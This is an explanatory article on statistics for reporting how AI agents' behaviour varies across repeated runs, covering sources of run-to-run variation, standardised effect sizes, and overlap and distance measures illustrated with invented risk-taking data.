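# Reporting how AI agent behaviour varies across repeated runs: effect sizes, overlap and variance components

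## Runs, behaviour scores and the distributions they form

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly taking actions, such as searching files, calling other software or placing orders, and reading the results. The same agent will often behave differently when given the same task twice, so describing its behaviour, such as how much of a budget it puts at risk, requires observing it many times and summarising the results. Most of the statistical tools for this are old. Psychologists and medical researchers use them to measure how far two groups differ, how much the groups overlap, and how much of the variation comes from each source. But they built these tools for people sampled from a population, and repeated attempts by one program only partly resemble such a sample.

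A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. An *instance* is the running copy of the model that carries out the run. The *condition* is everything the researcher holds constant over a set of runs, including the model version, prompt, tools, sampling settings and environment. Each run yields a *behaviour score*, which is the number or category recorded, such as whether the agent fixed a bug or what share of the budget it staked. The scores from many runs in one condition form a *distribution*, which consists of the possible scores and how often each occurs.

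### Why runs of one agent differ

Much of the variation starts with sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for a different action, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and refuses with 0.019. The same request therefore leads to something other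 than an order lookup in a little over a third of runs. The probability of a lookup rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. An unusual draw can have more effect in an agent than in a chatbot, where it may change only the wording, because the agent's text becomes a command and the command's result becomes part of what the model reads next.

In practice, runs aren't always identical even at "temperature 0", which means always taking the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and batch size affects how the hardware splits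 up its sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the twelve combinations of 9.15 percentage points on a small set of competition problems and about 1 point on a larger mathematics set. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the competition problems disappeared. The 9-point figure is a warning rather than an estimate of typical variation, since the models are small and few researchers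 would change chips halfway through a set of runs. Rounding may also matter above temperature 0 because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, it changes the token probabilities themselves. Exact repetition is possible, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a tractable engineering problem, though current solutions run somewhat slower.

Runs can differ because the environment outside the model changes. A web page may change between runs, a database may gain a row, or a request may time out and the agent retry. A researcher can repeat the random draws by fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, but Hydari and Iqbal note that this doesn't stop a web page from changing. Keeping the environment the same requires recording or freezing it.

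Some tasks also require the agent to talk to a user, often played by a second language model. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats this simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus, which seems right, since its replies are normally sampled too. Most evidence on how much the simulated user matters comes from swapping one for another, which changes the condition rather than repeating it. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent earned a mean reward from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on which model played the user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), also with a GPT-5.5 agent, found standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 on its two success measures. The tasks differ, and a range is always wider than a standard deviation, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The simulated user could also add variation between repeated runs. In *UserProxyBench*, the agent's pass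 rate was 0.52 lower when the simulated user departed from its assigned goal, and the same simulator may do that in one run but not the next.

The last source of variation is the grader, which is often another language model when no automatic test exists. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two such judges choose between the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. The rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight questions per judge exceeded 20%. These rates are higher because Yagubyan picked answers of similar quality and shuffled which came first, so some of the flips reflect a preference for the first position. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also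 found low self-consistency in language-model judges, whereas *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reran its judge three times and got almost the same scores. But those scores are averages for whole models, in which flips on single items can largely cancel out.

### How far scores move when nothing changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect for coding agents. They paired each of three language models with each of two scaffolds, the software that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. They tested these six agents at two temperatures, 0 and the one recommended for the model. They ran each of the twelve conditions ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from GitHub that uses automated tests to decide whether the agent succeeded. The resulting 60,000 runs involved no simulated user or language-model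 judge that could add variation.

Papers and leaderboards commonly report the share of tasks solved in a single sweep through such a benchmark, with one run per task. Over ten sweeps of the same condition, the highest and lowest shares differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the condition. The widest gap, from 60.6% to 66.6%, occurred at temperature 0. A new agent that beats an old one by two or three points on one sweep each may therefore be no better.

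Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores less variable. The standard deviation across sweeps was between 0.7 and 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and between 1.0 and 1.8 at temperature 0, and it did not fall for any of the six agents. Ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance, and the lack of any visible decrease is the safer finding. However, DeepSWE-preview, in the simpler of the two scaffolds, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Choosing temperature 0 to remove noise may therefore change the behaviour being measured without removing the noise.

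Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of that same agent diverged early, with the median pair first differing at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens of the agent's output were identical in both runs. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the next command, one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The run with the narrower search put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded. The example shows how a small difference in wording can lead to a different outcome, but because it was hand-picked, it can't establish how often that happens.

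The variation is much larger than a few points on single tasks. DeepSWE-preview in the other scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on average at temperature 1. Over five runs per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so more than a third of the tasks had both successes and failures.

### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

In an invented data set, two agents, A and B, each make 100 runs of one task, dividing a budget between cash and a risky asset. The behaviour score is the percentage of the budget that goes into the risky asset, and it has only five possible levels.

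| Share in the risky asset | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, runs (invented) | 10 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Agent B, runs (invented) | 5 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 15 |

The *mean* $\bar{x}$ is the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs $n$. It is 43.75 for Agent A and 56.25 for Agent B. The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean:

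$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

The divisor is $n-1$ because the mean is calculated from the same runs, which therefore tend to lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. In the invented data, $s$ is about 25.0 for Agent A and 27.4 for Agent B.

The *standard error* is the standard deviation that the mean itself would show if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. Its formula follows from the way variances add. If single runs have variance $\sigma^2$ and do not influence one another, the sum of $n$ runs has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$, so the estimate is

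$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For the invented agents, this gives standard errors of 2.5 and 2.7. With 10,000 runs each in the same proportions, the standard errors would drop to about 0.25 and 0.27, but the standard deviations would stay at 25.0 and 27.4. More runs give the researcher a more precise estimate of the average, which is what the standard error measures, but they don't reduce how much the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, which is what the standard deviation measures.

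The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report look small because they are for an average over 500 tasks, so they behave like standard errors. If chance variation is independent across tasks, averaging over 500 divides the spread by $\sqrt{500}$, about 22. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps then corresponds to roughly 34 points for a single run scored 0 or 100.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range built by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 38.9 to 48.6 for Agent A and 50.9 to 61.6 for Agent B. The interval estimates the mean, but people often misread it as the range where most runs fall. In the invented data, none of the 200 runs falls inside its own agent's interval, because the only possible scores are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The formula relies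 on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals understate the uncertainty when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points, so the limits here, based on 100 runs per agent, are approximate.

All of this assumes that the runs are *independent and identically distributed* draws. Runs are independent if, once the condition is known, the result of one gives no information about the result of another. They are identically distributed if every run has the same chances of each score. Starting each run fresh helps with independence, but a memory file shared by several instances would destroy it. If the model were updated without notice after run 60, the last 40 runs would come from a different distribution. The standard error formula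 does not detect either problem, and its result is usually too small when runs resemble one another. It also does not specify what larger set of possible runs the 100 are supposed to represent.

### What the next run will do

The counts and the standard deviation show how much one agent varies in a fixed condition. Measuring how far two agents differ, relative to how much each varies by itself, takes a different calculation. In the invented data, the means differ by 12.5 points. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.50^2 + 2.74^2} \approx 3.7$, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 20 points, and Agent B very probably takes more risk on average. But 12.5 points is only about half the standard deviation of either agent. Cohen's d expresses this comparison as a single number, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. With enough runs, even a half-point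 difference would be statistically clear, but it would still not help predict a particular run.

Someone about to give one of these agents a budget cares about what it will do on the next run. If the condition stays the same, the invented counts give Agent A about a 20% chance of staking at least three quarters of the budget, and Agent B about a 40% chance. But Agent B also has about a 25% chance of staking a quarter or less. The means alone don't show how far the two distributions overlap.

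The same two means, 43.75 and 56.25, could come from very different agents. If Agent A staked 50% in 75 of its 100 runs and 25% in the rest, while Agent B staked 50% in 75 runs and 75% in the rest, no run of B would score below any run of A. The means would also be the same if Agent A staked everything in 43 runs, three quarters in one and nothing in 56, while Agent B staked everything in 56, a quarter in one and nothing in 43. Each agent would then be roughly as likely to stake everything as nothing in its next run. In the invented data set, Agent A stakes the entire budget in 5 of 100 runs and Agent B in 15. Those counts would be zero for both agents in the first variation, and 43 and 56 in the second.

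## Standardised differences between means

In all three versions of the invented data, the *raw difference*, the gap between the two means in the units of the behaviour score, is 12.5 percentage points. *Cohen's d*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, divides it by the pooled standard deviation $s_p$ and so differs between the versions:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

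The pooled standard deviation, $s_p$, is the square root of the average of the two variances, each weighted by its agent's number of runs minus one. The invented agents have variances of about 623 and 750, which average to 687, so $s_p$ is 26.2 and d is 12.5 / 26.2, or about 0.48. In the version where each agent stakes 50% in 75 of its runs, $s_p$ is 10.9 and d is 1.15. In the nearly all-or-nothing version, $s_p$ is 49.7 and d is 0.25.

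### Hedges' g, Glass's delta and Cohen's h

With few runs, d comes out too large on average. The standard deviation is itself an estimate, and an estimate that is too low raises d by more than an equally wrong high one lowers it. If the true value is 26, dividing 12.5 by 16 gives 0.78 and dividing it by 36 gives 0.35. Those average to 0.56, when the correct answer is 0.48. The statistician Larry Hedges worked out a correction for bell-shaped data, and the corrected figure usually goes by the name *Hedges' g*:

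$$g \approx d\left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_A+n_B)-9}\right)$$

With 100 runs per agent, the factor is 0.996 and hardly matters. With five, it is 0.90, which would reduce a d of 0.48 to 0.43. Expensive agents are often run only five or ten times, so the correction is worth making. However, it removes only the average error, and a single d from five runs can easily be wrong by much more than that.

*Glass's delta*, proposed by the education researcher Gene Glass, divides the difference between means by the standard deviation of one group, normally the control group. It suits comparisons between an established baseline agent and a modified version whose spread may also have changed. In the invented data, delta is 12.5 / 25.0 = 0.50 with Agent A as the baseline and 0.46 with Agent B as the baseline.

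The choice matters more when the spreads differ a lot, because the pooled figure then depends on how many runs each agent made. Suppose a steady agent had a standard deviation of 5, an erratic one had 40, and their means differed by the same 12.5 points. With 100 runs each, d would be 0.44. With 900 runs of the steady agent and 100 of the erratic one, d would be 0.93, though neither agent's behaviour had changed.

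Some behaviour scores are yes or no, such as whether the agent staked at least three quarters of the budget. *Cohen's h* compares two such proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A}$$

The transformation is used because the variance of a yes-or-no score, $p(1-p)$, depends on $p$. After the transformation, the sampling variance of an estimated proportion is close to $1/n$ whatever the proportion is. A gap near 0 or 1 therefore gives a larger h than an equal gap in the middle. In the invented data, 20% of Agent A's runs and 40% of Agent B's stake at least three quarters of the budget, which gives h = 0.44. For staking the entire budget, the rates are 5% and 15%, and h is 0.34. The same ten-point gap between 45% and 55% would give only 0.20. The largest possible h is π, about 3.14, whereas d has no upper limit.

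### Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large in his textbook on statistical power, first published in 1969. He was writing for psychologists who had to choose a sample size before they knew how large an effect to expect, and he offered the labels as a fallback when they had nothing better. For example, he counted the height difference between 15- and 16-year-old girls as small and the difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls as large.

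The height example works because girls of a given age differ in height by an amount that no researcher sets. A researcher can recruit a narrower sample, but the population has its own spread, so a d of 0.5 measured in one city means roughly the same as a d of 0.5 measured in another. But an agent's spread depends on the temperature, the number of prompt wordings and the variety of tasks, which the experimenter chooses, and each of these choices changes the denominator of d.

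The labels also don't show how much a difference matters in practice. The difference between the invented agents is just short of medium on Cohen's scale, but Agent B is twice as likely to stake three quarters of the budget or more.

### How low spread inflates d

If the standard deviation in both conditions were 5 instead of about 26, the same gap of 12.5 points would give d = 2.5. An experimenter could reduce the standard deviation this much without changing how much risk either agent takes on average, for example by using a single prompt wording. When runs are spread over ten wordings and some of them make the agent bolder, the standard deviation includes those differences, which a single wording removes.

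Temperature is the other obvious setting, but lowering it can change the means as well as the spread. Suppose each invented agent chose its share with a single token, and the counts matched that token's probabilities at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares each probability before the software rescales them to add up to 1. The raw difference would then be 13.5 points, close to what it was, while the pooled standard deviation would fall to 19.6 and d would rise to 0.69. At temperature 0.25, the raw difference would fall to 9.6 points and d would be 0.73. At temperature 0, both agents would always stake 50%, the most likely choice for each, and d would be zero divided by zero. Real agents reach such a decision through many tokens, so their scores won't follow this pattern exactly.

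Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, observed the inflation directly. They gave four language models the questions from 14 psychology experiments that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, had already repeated with people. One experiment tests whether people are more willing to travel 20 minutes for a $20 discount when the item is cheap. They collected 1,000 answers for each setup, at temperatures between 0.1 and 1.5. Twelve effect sizes exceeded 4 at the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeded 2. In some setups the answers varied so little that no effect size could be calculated. Hedges' correction changes almost nothing with 1,000 answers per setup, so it doesn't fix the inflation.

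In most of the 14 studies the effect sizes shrank as the temperature rose, which fits the explanation that low spread had made them large. But Saynova and colleagues also found three cases in which changing the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one. A smaller denominator can't reverse a sign, so in those cases the means must have moved. The comparison across temperatures is also uneven, because the researchers dropped a study whenever too many answers were unusable. At temperature 1.5, only 5 of the 14 studies remained for two of the models.

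They describe the low-temperature effect sizes as biased, which is right for their purpose of predicting what happens with people. But if two agents will actually operate at temperature 0.1 and their runs hardly vary, a d of 20 correctly indicates that one could identify the agent from almost any single run. It does not measure how much more risk one agent takes, and comparing it with a d from people or from another temperature would be a mistake.

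### How much of the inflation comes from spread

A wider gap between the means can also produce a large d, and the Many Labs comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) separated them in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 US adults and prompted a model to answer as each of them, using GPT-4o at first and Claude Opus 5.5 in a revised version. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, a short self-description, survey answers, a two-hour interview, or the survey and interview together. The people and their simulations both took part in five published experiments that compared conditions, which gave a human d and a simulated d for each experiment.

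The human values of d ranged from 0.04 to 0.90, and most of the simulated values were several times larger. Giving the model more information about the person reduced this exaggeration, but most of it remained. The median ratio of simulated to human d was 8.2 when the model had only demographic details, 5.8 with self-descriptions, 5.5 with surveys, 5.2 with interviews and 4.9 with surveys and interviews together.

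The ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{d_{\text{sim}}}{d_{\text{human}}} = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{sim}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{human}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{human}}}{s_{\text{sim}}}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor has a share of the total. Park and colleagues did this for the four experiments with a clear human effect. Smaller spread accounted for 36% to 38% of the inflation in the three kinds of simulation built from surveys, interviews or both, 40% with self-descriptions, and 54% with demographic details alone. Wider gaps between the conditions accounted for the rest. As a rough illustration, a 37% share of a 4.9-fold ratio corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 from spread and 2.7 from the gap. A realistic spread would therefore have reduced the inflation, but the simulations would still have overstated the effects.

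One of the five experiments shows how unstable d can be when there is almost no spread. Its outcome was a yes-or-no choice, and in the demographic version all 513 simulated people in one condition made the choice, while only 1 of 539 in the other did. This gave d = 32.4, compared with 0.33 for the human participants. All the variation in the denominator came from that one exception. With two exceptions, d would have been about 23, and with none it would have been undefined. Cohen's h for the same counts is 3.06, close to its maximum, and one exception more or less would barely change it. Reporting the median ratio kept this case, where d was roughly 98 times the human value, from dominating the summary.

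The newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, exaggerated more than GPT-4o. With interview prompts, its median ratio was 5.2, against 3.3 for GPT-4o. It also repeated 96% of its answers when given a standard survey again, against 79% for GPT-4o. If later models continue to vary less, d will tend to rise even where the raw differences do not. But two models and five experiments are weak evidence for a trend, and the GPT-4o simulations used a more elaborate prompt.

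Inflated effect sizes can mislead anyone who uses them to choose a sample size. Excluding the experiment with almost no human effect, the effects from the interview simulations implied that 3 to 20 people per condition would be enough, while the human effects implied 21 to 145. Someone who uses a pilot at a lower temperature to plan a set of agent runs could also choose too few.

### A standard deviation over what?

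Those simulated values of d use the standard deviation across different simulated people, each answering once. Using the standard deviation across repeated answers from one simulated person would give a different d for the same difference between means. Published figures often leave this ambiguous, because the term "standard deviation" doesn't indicate what varied.

At the recommended temperatures, the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 points between sweeps and roughly 34 between single runs. A three-point lead over another agent with the same spread would be d = 2 if the unit is a sweep and d = 0.09 if the unit is a run. The larger value is relevant to someone comparing leaderboard entries, and the smaller to someone with one bug to fix.

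In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports d = 0.75 for the difference between two measures of consistency, but the unit of this d is easy to mistake. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Each combination of model and task received two scores from 0 to 1. One measured how similar the ten runs were in which tools they called and in what order. The other measured how far the runs agreed on the arguments passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates. The averages were 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments.

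Each of those scores summarises ten runs, so the standard deviation measures variation between the 114 combinations of model and task, not between single runs. A d of 0.75 means that the gap of 0.18 is large compared with how much consistency varies between combinations. A benchmark of more uniform tasks would probably have produced a higher d from the same gap.

The scores are also paired, since every combination has one of each. For paired scores, researchers sometimes replace the pooled standard deviation with the standard deviation of the differences, which gives a figure often written $d_z$. It equals the paired t statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs. When the two sets of scores have equal spread and correlation $r$,

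$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

The two agree at $r = 0.5$, but at $r = 0.9$ $d_z$ is more than twice as large. The choice makes little difference here. Yagubyan gives t = 8.41 for 114 pairs, which implies a $d_z$ of about 0.79, and the published confidence intervals imply a pooled-denominator d of about 0.8, so both are close to 0.75. If the same tasks are hard for both agents in a comparison, the correlation could be high, and a reader who didn't know which denominator the researcher used could misjudge the gap by a factor of two or more.

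The unit also determines what a label such as "small" could mean. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can control their own internal activations. A model repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score that a simple classifier computed from its activations. The paper compared the classifier's final output when the score rewarded one direction with its final output when the score rewarded the opposite direction. The difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 tests, but every d and h was below 0.5, and the paper described the effects as small and of limited practical impact.

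The models always chose the top-scoring token, so the denominator measures how much the classifier's output differs among about 250 sentences, not random variation between runs. If every sentence shifted by the same amount, the effect would count as small in a varied set of sentences and large in a uniform one. "Small" therefore means small relative to the differences between sentences, and Cohen's scale doesn't show that such a shift would be unimportant. The paper's broader conclusion also rests on the effects being inconsistent across models and datasets.

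In the checklist in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends that researchers define the unit of analysis before the experiment and state it in the report. Lin also lists significance inflated by low response variance as a common failure, and advises calibrating effect sizes when outcomes vary little.

### Raw or standardised units

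These problems are some reason not to standardise at all. The psychologist Thom Baguley argued in *Standardized or simple effect size* (2009), an article about research with people, that the raw difference is usually better to report. A standardised difference also depends on features of the study unrelated to the size of the effect, he argued, such as the reliability of the measurement and the range of participants.

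Both apply to agents. If a grader added random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points to the invented scores, the pooled standard deviation would rise to about 33 and d would fall from 0.48 to 0.38, but the expected raw difference would still be 12.5 points. Restricting the range raises d instead, as with the single prompt wording. Raw units are also easier to act on. On a budget of $1,000, Agent B puts $125 more at risk on average, and a reader can decide whether that matters without knowing any statistics.

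The usual argument for standardising is that raw units can't be compared across tasks. One test of risk-taking might record the share of a budget, another the number of times an agent continues when it could stop and keep its winnings, and another a rating from 1 to 7. Averaging those raw differences would be meaningless. Even within one task, a rating point has no obvious meaning, so dividing a difference in ratings by the standard deviation at least gives the reader something to compare it with.

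Dividing each task's difference by that task's standard deviation only makes the numbers look comparable. A gap of 2.4 points with a standard deviation of 5 gives the same 0.48 as the 12.5-point gap between the invented agents. The two gaps are about equally easy to detect from a given number of runs, but one involves five times as much money, so whether they are the same size depends on what the reader wants to know. A ratio of raw differences is sometimes a better comparison. In the experiments with simulated people, dividing the simulated gap by the human gap would have cancelled the units in each experiment without using either standard deviation.

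A compromise is to standardise by a *fixed reference* standard deviation. The researcher measures the spread once per task, in a condition chosen beforehand, and uses it for every agent and temperature. That condition could be a baseline agent at its normal deployment settings, with a realistic range of prompts. Lowering the temperature in a later experiment would then change the result only if it changed the means. Park and colleagues used this approach for survey answers, dividing the distance between simulated and human means by the human standard deviation. The average distance was 0.31 with demographic prompts and 0.16 with both surveys and interviews. The simulations' lack of spread could not inflate either figure.

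| What the reader wants to know | Suitable figure | Invented data |
|---|---|---|
| How much more Agent B stakes on average | Raw difference | 12.5 points |
| How large the gap is beside the run-to-run variation of both agents | d, or g with few runs | 0.48 |
| How far a changed agent has moved from a baseline, in units of the baseline's variation | Glass's delta | 0.50, with Agent A as baseline |
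| How much more often Agent B stakes at least three quarters | Both rates, with h if a single figure is needed | 20% and 40%, h = 0.44 |
| How gaps compare across temperatures or tasks | Raw difference divided by a fixed reference standard deviation | 0.50, with Agent A's runs as reference |

The last row equals Glass's delta here because there is only one comparison. If someone repeated the experiment at a lower temperature, the two figures would differ, because Glass's delta would use the standard deviation of the new baseline runs while the fixed reference would stay at 25.0. Choosing the reference is still a judgement, and a researcher who picks an unusually steady agent will make every gap look large. Reporting the raw means and standard deviations alongside the standardised figure lets readers substitute their preferred denominator.

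## How far two distributions overlap

Cohen's d and its variants are zero whenever two agents have equal means, even if they behave very differently. Adding a third agent, Agent C, to the invented data set shows how this can happen.

| Share in the risky asset | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, runs (invented) | 10 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Agent B, runs (invented) | 5 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
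| Agent C, runs (invented) | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 40 |

Agents A and C both have a mean of 43.75, so d is 0. But Agent C stakes either nothing or everything in 90 of its 100 runs, while Agent A does so in 15.

### Overlap and total variation distance

When scores fall into separate levels or categories, the *overlap* of two distributions is the sum of the smaller shares:

$$OVL = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

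Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of the two agents' runs, respectively, at level $i$. For the invented Agents A and B, the smaller shares at each level are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to an overlap of 0.80. For Agents A and C, the overlap is 0.25. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions with no level in common have an overlap of 0.

For a continuous score, such as a response time, the overlap is the area under both density curves, $\int \min(f(x), g(x))\,dx$. Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, note that stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change this area, as long as the scores stay in the same order. The overlap between two agents' stakes is therefore the same whether the researcher records dollars or the logarithm of dollars, but d would usually differ.

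Overlap is also 1 minus the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, so $\min(p_i, q_i) = \frac{1}{2}(p_i + q_i - |p_i - q_i|)$. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so summing over the levels gives $OVL = 1 - TV$. For Agents A and B, the absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, so $TV$ is half their sum, or 0.20.

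Total variation distance is also the largest gap between two agents in how often the answer to any one yes-or-no question about the score is "yes". For Agents A and B, the gap is largest when the question is whether the agent stakes at least three quarters of the budget. A does so in 20% of its runs and B in 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

Overlap also determines how well someone could identify the agent from the score of a single run. If both agents are equally likely, the best strategy is to name the one that produces the observed score more often, which is right with probability $1 - OVL/2$. That probability is 60% for Agents A and B, not much better than a coin toss, and 87.5% for Agents A and C.

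### Calculating the overlap from d

Two bell curves with the same standard deviation cross halfway between their means, which is $d/2$ standard deviations from each. The area they share consists of one tail of each curve, so

$$OVL = 2\Phi(-|d|/2)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the invented Agents A and B, this gives 0.81, very close to the 0.80 from the counts, because both distributions have a single peak and similar spreads. For Agents A and C, the formula gives 1 when the overlap is really 0.25. It can fail just as badly for bell curves with different spreads. If the means are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 5, the true overlap is about 0.35, but the formula again gives 1.

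The two measures are easy to misread together. Pastore and Calcagnì simulated two skewed groups with standard deviations of 1.78 and 4.32 and found d = 0.59 and an overlap of 0.64. Under the normal formula, a d of 0.59 corresponds to an overlap of 0.77, so the groups differ more than d suggests, which makes sense because their spreads differ too. Pastore and Calcagnì instead concluded that the groups were less different than d had suggested.

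### Probability of superiority, Cliff's delta and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The *probability of superiority* is the chance that a random run of one agent scores above a random run of another, with ties counted as half. The invented Agents A and B have 100 runs each, which makes 10,000 possible pairs. Agent B stakes more in 5,025 of them, Agent A stakes more in 2,475, and 2,500 are ties. The probability of superiority for Agent B is therefore (5,025 + 1,250) / 10,000, or about 0.63.

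*Cliff's delta* is the share of pairs in which one agent scores higher minus the share in which the other does. For Agents B and A, it is 0.5025 − 0.2475 = 0.255. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither agent tends to score higher. Cliff's delta always equals twice the probability of superiority minus 1, so a report can present either measure without losing information.

Agent C is unusual in having many zero stakes and many full stakes, but its probability of superiority over Agent A (0.46) and its Cliff's delta (−0.085) don't show this. The zero stakes are lower than most of Agent A's stakes and the full stakes are higher than most, so they nearly cancel out.

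*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$JSD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Levels that an agent never uses contribute zero to that agent's sum. The result is the average information, in bits, that one score provides about which of two equally likely agents produced it. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no levels. For the invented data, it is 0.043 between Agents A and B and 0.47 between Agents A and C.

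The divergence gives more weight than overlap does to behaviour that one agent never shows. If an agent goes from never staking everything to doing so in 5% of runs, that outcome adds 0.025 bits to the divergence. If the rate rises from 45% to 50%, it adds about 0.001 bits. Both changes reduce the overlap by the same amount. Someone worried about rare, extreme bets may therefore prefer the divergence, though bits are harder to explain than a shared percentage.

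### Direction and distance

An overlap of 0.80 doesn't show whether Agent A or Agent B takes more risk, because the value stays the same if the two agents are swapped. The probability of superiority shows which agent tends to take more risk.

Overlap also does not measure how far apart the levels are. Suppose 20 of the invented Agent A's runs moved from a 50% stake to a 25% stake. The changed agent would have an overlap of 0.80 with the original, and its mean stake would be 5 points lower. If those runs moved from 50% to 100% instead, the overlap would still be 0.80, but the mean would be 10 points higher.

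The *Wasserstein distance* takes this into account. It is the smallest average distance by which someone would have to move one agent's runs to reproduce the other agent's distribution. For scores on a single scale, it is the area between the two cumulative distributions, $F_A$ and $F_B$, which give the share of runs at or below each score:

$$W = \int |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|\,dx$$

The two changes to Agent A have Wasserstein distances of 5 and 10 points. The distance between Agents A and B is 12.5 points, the same as the raw difference in means, because runs only have to move up to turn Agent A's distribution into Agent B's. The distance between Agents A and C is 27.5 points, which is larger than their difference in means because some runs have to move up and others down, and opposite moves cancel out in the mean.

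| Measure (invented data) | B compared with A | C compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 0.48 | 0 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Probability of superiority | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Cliff's delta | 0.255 | −0.085 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.043 | 0.47 |
| Wasserstein distance | 12.5 points | 27.5 points |

The Wasserstein distance has the same units as the score, so it is no easier to compare across tasks than a raw difference. It also requires the distances between possible outcomes to be meaningful, as they are for shares of a budget. Overlap is better suited to categories such as "asked for clarification" and "refused", which have no meaningful distance between them.

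### Conflicting formulas for the probability of superiority

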